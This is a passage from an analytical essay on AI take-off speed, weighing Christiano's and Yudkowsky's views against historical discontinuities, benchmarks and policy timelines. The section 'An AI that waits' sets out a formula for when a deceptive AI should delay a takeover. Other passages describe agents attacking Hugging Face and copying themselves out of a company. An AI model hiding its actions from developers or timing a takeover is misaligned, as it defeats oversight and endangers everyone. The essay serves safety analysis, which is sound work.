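| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
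| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years and then doubles in the fifth. If human output also grew by 1 per cent a year, total output would fully double in the first four years, so this take-off would count as slow. Yet AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the economy at the start, and the first unmistakable growth figure appears just two years before the end.

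Christiano's measure can also mislead in the other direction. Binder's estimates of how fast industry could grow imply that a superintelligence that arrived tomorrow might take about five years to double world output. That take-off could count as slow by this measure, even though people had lost their chance to prepare before it began.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then argued with him about it in a chat later posted on the EA Forum. Yudkowsky accepts that a decisive AI will have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a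 tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor as an example of how a small change can have an abrupt result. Each neutron in a reactor leads, on average, to k neutrons in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky says a reactor that almost worked existed only an hour before the one that did.

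Christiano replied that AI should overtake people at AI research when it is roughly as fast as they are, and he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. The reactor example partly supports his view, because growth just above the threshold takes many generations. With k at 1.001, one doubling takes 693 generations. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if a round of AI improvement took a day, 693 rounds would take almost two years. A threshold therefore produces a sudden take-off only if the rounds are very short or k quickly rises well above 1.

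They also disagreed about whether the economy would give any warning. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone died, because he thought regulation holds back most industries more than a lack of technology does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. Christiano answered that factories, robots, solar panels and chips could still improve a great deal, and that some countries would probably allow it.

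Yudkowsky and Christiano each accused the other of holding a view that no evidence could count against. Yudkowsky said that whatever happened, somebody could look back, find earlier systems that pointed towards it and call the result gradual. Christiano said that Yudkowsky kept claiming past surprises as victories without having predicted them. They discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, but found it hard to write one on which their predictions differed.

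Five years later, Christiano's account of how AI itself would develop looks more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected programming assistants to improve gradually from nearly useless until they greatly sped up programming and began to automate AI research, which is broadly what happened. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. But world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, and Yudkowsky's view that the economy would hardly react has been more accurate.

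### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the rating of the best chess program. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new figure had come. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, was rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the record came 95 years early.

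They called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a substantial jump | 20 |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 |
| Trends with a large and robust jump | 12 |
| Substantial jumps in all | 88 |
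| Events that caused a large and robust jump | 10 |

The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are loose upper limits on how common jumps are in general. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, and several involve the kind of threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. Aeroplanes grew steadily faster after 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners, which put the record 351 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons were an even bigger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, while the first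 nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

But people could have seen some of these jumps coming. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the 1957 leap in speed from long-range missiles. This suggests tracking not only an AI's general test scores but also the abilities it would need for a takeover, such as hiding its actions from its developers.

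The survey also gives some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are working hardest to improve. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 substantial jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Designers can push one feature a long way by sacrificing others. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace leaves open whether more effort makes jumps rarer.

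The steamship *Great Eastern* supports Yudkowsky's complaint about curves that people draw afterwards. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s. Yet by many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a substantial jump, but a jump only counted as substantial if it was at least ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped to start the boom in neural networks, was a few years ahead of its trend, so it did not count. A dangerous AI that came five years early would not count either, but it could leave safety researchers with five fewer years to prepare.

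A jump may also be a sign that more fast progress will follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

### Two tests that AI nearly mastered

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025, and 97.6 per cent on a revised version 14 months later.

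Steady progress could produce these apparent jumps in scores. Suppose a model's odds of solving a FrontierMath problem doubled about every six weeks. Its score would rise from 5 to 59 per cent in seven months and to 97.6 per cent in fourteen, and it would take only about six months to get from 20 to 80 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the first and last scores alone whether progress jumped in between. AI Impacts' method would not help much, because it compares a new result with an earlier trend, and these tests are too new to have one.

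Scores also depend on the software around the model. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, the same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The setup alone made a difference of 30 percentage points, so an AI's measured ability could rise sharply overnight without a new model.

Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that AIs have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever people can check the answers and give AIs thousands of rounds of practice. That is slow compared with Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks, but still a short time in which to pass laws.

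### Continuous growth that is too fast to follow

Whether people can respond in time depends more on how far AI advances while they respond than on how smoothly it progresses. If AI capability doubles every D months and people need R months to respond, capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) in that time. The table shows this growth for a government that needs a year to respond.

| Time per doubling | Growth in capability before the government acts |
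|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

Each doubling may also take less time than the last. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano described AI research accelerating continuously, with doublings that take 12 months, then 6, then 3. An inspector who visited once a year would see one doubling at the first visit, and if the pattern continued, all the others would happen before the second. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. They add that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, after which those benchmarks can't measure further progress.

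The pattern may not continue, for the reasons Naam and others give. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last.

Christiano now thinks events could move very fast. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, records a November interview in which Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development, and the chance of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. This hardly contradicts his essay, which was about whether weaker AIs come first, but the gap between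 the weaker AIs and the decisive one now looks much shorter than his measure suggests. In 2021 he said his prediction would be wrong if AI transformed the solar system by 2025, though not if things merely felt crazy.

People outside the companies also see progress late and in large steps. If a company's best model doubles in capability every three months and the company releases one every six, each release is four times as capable as the one before. If it held its models back for eighteen months, the next release would be 64 times as capable. Christiano said in 2021 that the size of the steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release models. The delay is already a practical problem. Anthropic and OpenAI found the recent weaknesses in encryption with models that nobody outside the companies could use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

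### Removing the last people from the work

Narayanan expects no jump even when AI can do every separate task in most office jobs. People would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks, so they would continue to limit the pace. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but the companies release software only moderately faster and still need their engineers.

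But if people are holding back a much faster process, removing them would cause a jump in speed. By Amdahl's law, if people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the project goes only about 9 times as fast. If AI also does the last tenth at that speed, the whole project goes 100 times as fast.

Christiano predicts in his essay that this will not happen, because people will be adding only a little to a process by the time they leave it completely. That is plausible if a company can hand over the remaining work piece by piece, with each handover bringing part of the gain, but less plausible if a law or contract keeps people involved until the day it expires.

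Narayanan also warns that AI research running in a closed loop could end human control, which he thinks people can otherwise keep through enough points of human contact, even as AI becomes more capable. He would therefore regulate the closed loop directly, which he thinks is more workable than limiting computing power. Given the 9-fold and 100-fold figures, a company might be tempted to close the loop.

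### What people could do with the time

In a gradual take-off, people would first see dangerous behaviour in AIs too weak to do lasting damage. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a danger before it becomes fatal. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest warning shot so far. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's idea of a takeover as the same incident "on steroids". In this scenario, a swarm of agents takes control of the company that made it and copies itself outside the company, and billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. The real incident gave investigators messages and altered records to study, which are far better evidence than an imagined incident.

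More time also gives developers more chances to find and correct flaws. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw in each generation of its models. With one generation before the decisive AI, the flaw survives 70 per cent of the time. With five it survives 17 per cent of the time, and with ten about 3 per cent. The calculation assumes that each search has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. More generations would not help if present methods cannot detect the flaw at all.

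Finally, weaker AIs could help to make stronger ones safe. Christiano thinks that grading models' work better, and stopping them from using tricks to earn good grades, will help for the next few generations. But he doesn't think any single current method is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and Patel reports that the main hope is for AIs to solve the problem during the intelligence explosion.

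That hope is reasonable for the amount of research. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, each step in capability comes with as much safety work as before. But people would have to judge ten years' worth of results in one year, and some of those results would come from AIs whose honesty is itself in doubt. Human judgement would then be the slowest step, and companies racing each other would be tempted to skip it.

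### An AI that waits

Yudkowsky doubts that there would be a useful warning shot, because a clever AI would not give one. He imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean from its developers. It does nothing, because they might still catch it. A later AI that is sure it can hide everything acts immediately. In this scenario, AI behaviour changes suddenly even though the ability to hide grows smoothly.

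A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let p be the chance that a takeover would succeed now, and p′ the chance that it would succeed next month. Let h be the chance that the AI loses its opportunity in the meantime, because its developer retrains it, replaces it or discovers its plan. If it cares only about whether a takeover succeeds, and has one attempt, it does better to wait whenever

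(1 − h) × p′ > p

If waiting a month would raise an AI's chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, or from 5 to 6 per cent, it should wait unless h, its chance of losing the opportunity during that month, is more than about 17 per cent. A developer that replaces its models every three months makes h about 33 per cent a month, so in either case the AI would do better to act straight away. An attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success would nearly always fail, and would give people a very clear warning.

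This protection disappears if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, because then it loses little when its developer replaces it. It also disappears if the AI has copied itself to computers its developer does not control. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a year without incidents as proof of safety, but it does not show that every AI would stay quiet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait until they were sure of escaping notice, and careless AIs will probably go on causing incidents before careful ones do.

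### Warnings that people miss

People may also see a warning and do little about it. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave Covid as an example. Once rich countries had most of their own vaccines, he said, they did not hurry to build more vaccine factories, and regulators kept to their usual pace. He also expects people to mistake some warnings for good news. An early AI that partly understood its situation would avoid anything its developers might object to, and they would praise it for knowing what they wanted.

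Christiano has a similar worry about companies today. He thinks they probably lack the mature risk assessment and governance needed to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

Gradual evidence has nonetheless changed some minds. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how, within three months, Patel went from thinking superintelligence was most of a decade away at the earliest to expecting it by 2030 and possibly next year. But Patel interviews AI researchers for a living, and so probably follows the evidence more closely than most voters and legislators do. Patel opened the episode with a line from the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

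If that is right, a later pause would have more support. But Christiano wants companies to stop work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Waiting for a clearer warning would also mean stopping when each doubling took less time, so a few weeks' delay in reaching agreement would matter far more than it does today.

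### Control lost by degrees

Gradual growth in AI capability can be dangerous even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike, leave or refuse. As AI takes over their work, organisations lose that reason to look after people. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but with less and less effect, and each institution that relied on AI would put pressure on the others to do the same. People could lose control gradually, without any AI planning a takeover.

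Warning shots would not help much against this, because every step could look like an ordinary business decision. But people would have years or decades to notice that they were losing influence, and could use what was left to change the rules. If Narayanan is right, people who do essential work between automated tasks would also keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition gives every organisation a reason to automate that work as well.

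The economics writer Noah Smith has come to doubt that the intelligence explosion is the right thing for AI safety to argue about. He says nearly every discussion in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether to slow progress to prevent it. There is good reason to share his doubt, because gradual loss of control does not depend on an explosion, and neither does the help that today's models might give somebody making a known weapon. The speed of take-off still affects what people should do first, because laws and elections are suitable defences against a twenty-year decline but could not stop a three-week takeover.

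### Whether institutions are using the time

On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies signed on 29 September, so going from a promise to a deadline has taken about three months, which is fast for a government.

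However, the auditors will start before the standards exist. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an audit of the same length that began on 31 December would end in mid-March. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, the company would make as much progress during that audit as it used to make in about five months. The agreement is also voluntary and covers no Chinese company.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should decide in advance which events will make them reconsider their plans. One of their examples is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure, which may use a different definition, had risen rapidly to 26 per cent by August, so a government that adopted this trigger today might have to act on it very soon.

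The United Nations is moving more slowly. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. That would be very quick for such an international agreement, and AI may spread slowly enough to give governments more than a year before it changes most of the economy. But if they took the full year, they would finish in November 2027. By then, the year in which Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence would be ending, and governments would still have to put the framework into effect.
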